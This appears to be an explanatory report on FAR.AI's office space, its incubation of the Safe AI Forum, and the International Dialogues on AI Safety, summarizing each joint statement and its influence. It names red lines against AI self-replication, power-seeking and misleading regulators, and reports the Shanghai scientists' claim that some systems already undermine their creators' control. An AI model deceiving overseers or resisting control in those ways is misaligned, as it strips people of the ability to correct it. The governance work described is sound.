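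One reader of the post replied that Lightcone could have chosen its users more carefully. A member of the Lightcone team answered that the office existed to support the effective altruism community, and that Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to it. FAR.AI has more freedom to choose its members because it ties membership to a person's work rather than to a movement. Another reader had a higher opinion of the field than Habryka, who had said that a substantial share of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the subject look respectable. The reader put this group at 10 to 20 percent and thought most of the others were honestly trying to make progress.

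Before the office shut, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of benefits he had not known about, which also complicated the case for closing, and he became more hopeful about building something similar in the future.

### Other shared spaces

Lightcone did build a similar space in Berkeley, Lighthaven, which mainly hosts conferences and training programs. Only about 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, work there permanently. When a reader asked why Lightcone had returned to running a physical space, the team said it had never concluded that such spaces were unimportant, but had learned to charge wherever possible because free resources encouraged people to flatter whoever provided them. FAR.Labs charges for membership but not for visits, and a large grant makes up the difference.

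The closest counterpart to FAR.Labs in Berkeley is Constellation, which also combines office space with a program for visiting researchers. Mox, across the bay, is less specialized and also hosts groups working on other causes. According to *Introducing the Mox Guest Program*, FAR.AI is one of the partners in a program that lets staff of safety organizations use Mox for free twice a month. The London Initiative for Safe AI provides a similar shared base, and Gleave's website lists him as a board member. Researchers who cannot get a desk at FAR.Labs can try Constellation or Mox, so the office is less essential than it would be in a city with no alternatives.

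FAR.Labs is also less prominent in FAR.AI's plans than it was in 2023, when it was one of three pillars. FAR.AI's current home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, lists only events and grants under field-building. FAR.AI still employs a manager for the office. The three-year grant should run out in 2027, and FAR.AI will then have to find another donor, raise its fees or pay for more of the office itself.

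## The Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and is now an independent charity. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of scientists that each end in a joint statement. Five have taken place since October 2023, the first three under FAR.AI.

### How FAR.AI incubated the Forum

According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI organized the first dialogue with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research center that Stuart Russell founded. FAR.AI developed the event with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who went on to found the Safe AI Forum in late 2023. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and McGurk had led an engineering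 team at Meta, according to his profile on FAR.AI's site.

FAR.AI became the project's fiscal sponsor, as the Players Philanthropy Fund had once been for FAR.AI. A new American nonprofit has trouble raising money until it gets charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which can take months. Until then, donors can give to the sponsor and earmark the money for the project. The sponsor is legally responsible for how the project spends it, and many sponsors keep a percentage as a fee.

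In *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI said it had also supplied "institutional and strategic expertise". It did not say how much staff time this took or whether it charged a fee. Heide brought knowledge of Chinese policy that FAR.AI did not need for its other work. The project also depended on famous scientists who could persuade others to attend. FAR.AI had a useful connection to Russell, one of the four conveners, who had supervised Gleave's doctorate.

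Both sides meant the sponsorship to be temporary, and they began to transfer the Forum's activities once it had its own charitable status. FAR.AI's events page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the separation to the second half of 2024, but FAR.AI did not announce that the transfer was complete until May 1, 2025. Less than a week before that announcement, SCAI's conference biography *Fynn Heide* (2025) still described the Forum as FAR.AI's sponsored project. The transfer most likely started in late 2024 and took several months.

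Gleave then joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity, so he does not represent FAR.AI there. FAR.AI said his appointment would provide continuity and strategic guidance.

The Forum has since held two more dialogues and expanded its research, so the incubation achieved its basic purpose of producing an organization that could survive on its own. It is the only documented case of FAR.AI incubating an organization in this way. FAR.AI has also used "incubator" more loosely, for instance to describe its in-house testing of research ideas and its hopes for new organizations at FAR.Labs. Tenants at FAR.Labs get desks, but there is no sign that FAR.AI gave any of them a legal home.

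FAR.AI housed the Safe AI Forum until the Forum could operate independently. *What's New at FAR.AI* describes the AI Digest, a website that explains the progress of AI models to people without a technical background, as a collaboration with a separate organization, Sage Futures, so it is not a second example of this kind of support. One success, with Turing Award winners involved from the start, is not much evidence of how FAR.AI would do with a less prominent project.

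### Ditchley Park, 2023

The four conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao is a Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

They met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and released the statement on October 31. The organizers give that date for the event itself, but CHAI's press release of the same day, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, places the meeting earlier in the month. The statement came out just before officials from many countries met at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

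In the statement, IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments:

- require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives;
- monitor large data centers and make developers of the most advanced models undergo independent audits;
- define "red lines", and make sure that they can quickly shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies.

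The scientists also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. They did not say what the red lines should be.

### The Beijing red lines, 2024

They answered that question five months later in Beijing, where the Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a two-day meeting. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed five limits:

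1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
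5. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The limits on cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, so a regulator could in principle test systems against them before anyone was hurt. Other limits are harder to apply. Someone would have to decide when an increase in power is "undue", and the limit on self-improvement would not stop a company from using AI to build better AI, as long as people approved and helped.

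To enforce the limits, the participants wanted countries to register large training runs as well as models. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would stay within the limits, so regulators would not have to prove that a system was dangerous.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which does not name them or mention any commitment. The list of signatories on IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website includes executives from two major Chinese developers, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research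 at ByteDance, but shows nobody from a leading Western AI company as having signed in Beijing.

### The Venice proposals, 2024

The same four scientists convened the September 2024 dialogue in Venice, which the Forum held with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. This time they concentrated on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that safety research should be an area of cooperation, separate from states' competition to build more capable systems, and makes three proposals.

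**Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would work through a new international body to agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" (warning signs that would trigger action). The body could later enforce common standards, for example by restricting market access for countries that did not comply.

**Safety assurance.** A developer whose model passed a certain level of capability would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists the design was safe. Outside auditors would check the analysis, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks would shut a model down if someone used it under conditions the safety case did not cover.

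**Verification.** Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund research on ways to check developers' claims without exposing their secrets. The methods might include audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. States might eventually use these methods to check whether other states were keeping their promises.

The safety case is the most demanding of these. The signatories said that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. Read strictly, their proposal would therefore keep the most capable models off the market until it did. They asked for less money than before, saying that the new research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, but they no longer specified a third.

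The technology news site Futurism found the Venice statement detailed about remedies but vague about the risks and how they would arise. That criticism is fair of the statement on its own, although the signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines for examples.

The scientists presented the proposals to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The signatories included Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Zhipu AI's chief scientist. The Forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs but lets their employees take part and sign.

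### Shanghai, 2025

The first dialogue after the Forum became independent took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and was about deception by AI systems. The Forum's partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The scientists said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

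They made three demands. Developers should have to test their models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards. Countries should agree on red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards later.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, wrote in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) that much of the statement echoed the previous ones. It thought the tone was more urgent, because the earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so its assessment is informed but not independent.

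As in Beijing, the participants met senior Chinese officials and company executives afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, was one of the participants. Concordia AI believed this was his first trip to China, but FAR.AI had listed him among the attendees in Beijing the year before, so he may have joined that meeting remotely.

### London, 2026

The Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. The scientists shifted their focus from AI systems escaping control to people using AI to attack others. In their statement, which Tsinghua AIR (2026) published in Chinese and English, they predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They expected the misuse of biology to follow more slowly.

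The London recommendations are more practical than the earlier ones. On cyberattacks, the scientists asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding capability levels that would trigger testing and a delayed release. Defenders would get early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses, and developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous capabilities. On biology, the scientists wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. They also wanted developers to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, since developers can't withdraw these models once people have downloaded them.

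These recommendations suggest that the Beijing red lines have had little force. In 2024, the scientists said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. By 2026, they reported that frontier systems could do in hours the coding work that took expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Whether that crosses the line depends on how much human direction an attack still needs. But at Ditchley Park the scientists had proposed shutting down any system that crossed a red line, and in 2026 they asked instead for controls on access and time to strengthen defenses.

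### The Forum's research

The Forum also studies how rival states could cooperate on safety without helping each other militarily or commercially. Among its publications, 80,000 Hours' *Safe AI Forum* page lists *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

Its current projects take up practical problems from the dialogues. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a description for prospective research fellows, one project studies how Chinese and Western institutions could recognize each other's safety tests. Researchers would compare the two sides' risk thresholds, test designs and reporting formats, and look for secure ways to share results. Another project covers how countries could report serious incidents, investigate them together and communicate during a crisis. A third examines whether tools such as monitoring of computing power could make international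 promises credible.

This work could be useful even if governments never adopt the joint statements. Two countries can use the same format for incident reports without first agreeing on a global regime, and they would lose little if the attempt failed.

### Whether governments have listened

Zhang made the most direct claim of influence in FAR.AI's press release on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He said that the dialogues' results had been a "critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in making policy. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but he is also one of the conveners, and he did not name a law or policy that drew on the statements.

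Chinese officials attended the Beijing meeting, which a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described as "tacit official endorsement" of the forum and its outcomes. That may be too strong, since officials can attend a meeting just to listen or to be seen. Still, the Chinese government could easily have discouraged the meeting and did not.

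Similar language in later Chinese statements is weak evidence of the dialogues' influence, because Chinese officials were using it before the dialogues began. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official remarks, includes a speech that China's ambassador to the United Nations gave to the Security Council in July 2023. He compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button". The scientists held their first dialogue at Ditchley Park three months later. That same month, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for safer and more controllable AI.

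It therefore proves little that the chair's statement from Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, published by Jiemian News, insisted that AI remain under human control. The statement also warned that frontier AI threatens critical infrastructure, which is closer to what the scientists had said in London three months earlier, but by then governments had other reasons to worry about that.

China also set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, five months after the Venice signatories praised such institutes and asked states to fund them properly. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, instead thought that Beijing's support probably reflected a wish to take part in global discussions, and that innovation remained the government's priority.

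The dialogues are more likely to have influenced a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. It overlaps considerably with the Beijing and Venice statements, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. But it also resembles the frameworks of Western AI companies, so its ideas may have come from those instead. If the dialogues did contribute, they influenced a research laboratory with government ties rather than national law.

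"Red lines" have become a common phrase in international discussions. In July 2026, the UN secretary-general made them one of his four priorities for AI governance (IISD, 2026). The dialogues were among the early calls for red lines, but other groups had campaigned for them too.

### What agreement among scientists is worth

The statements are not binding, and the organizers choose whom to invite. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing dialogue, told Silicon UK that he found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and red lines. Agreement is less surprising, though, among people who came because they were already worried about AI. Of the 33 people on the Forum's list of Venice signatories, five, including Gleave, worked for the Forum or FAR.AI.

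Agreement on the word "safety" can also mislead. Chinese regulators use it to cover politically sensitive speech as well as dangerous capabilities. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that sample questions for testing Chinese chatbots treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. The dialogues largely avoid this confusion by naming specific dangers, such as weapons and self-replication. But a Chinese promise to strengthen "AI safety" could be mainly about censorship, so it would be poor evidence that officials had accepted the scientists' concerns.

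The dialogues are a form of "track II" diplomacy, unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew on earlier examples and called such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Heide soon co-founded the Forum, so he was not neutral about the format.

The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to Pugwash and its part in arms control. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, hosted the Venice dialogue. The nuclear powers eventually signed treaties, but no treaty has yet followed from the dialogues.

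One commenter on Slashdot objected that states had cooperated on nuclear weapons because the countries that already had them wanted to keep them from others. If that is right, governments are most likely to listen to scientists whose advice suits the leading powers. The London statement suits those powers better than the earlier statements did. Neither the US nor China wants terrorists or criminals to be able to shut down its power grid, whereas limits on self-improving AI would restrict both countries' own companies.

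Even then, both governments would have to act. The organizers report meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no comparable meeting with senior American officials. The official relationship has also become more difficult, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. This makes an unofficial channel more valuable, because scientists can keep talking when diplomats do not, but it also makes the two governments less likely to adopt the scientists' proposals soon.
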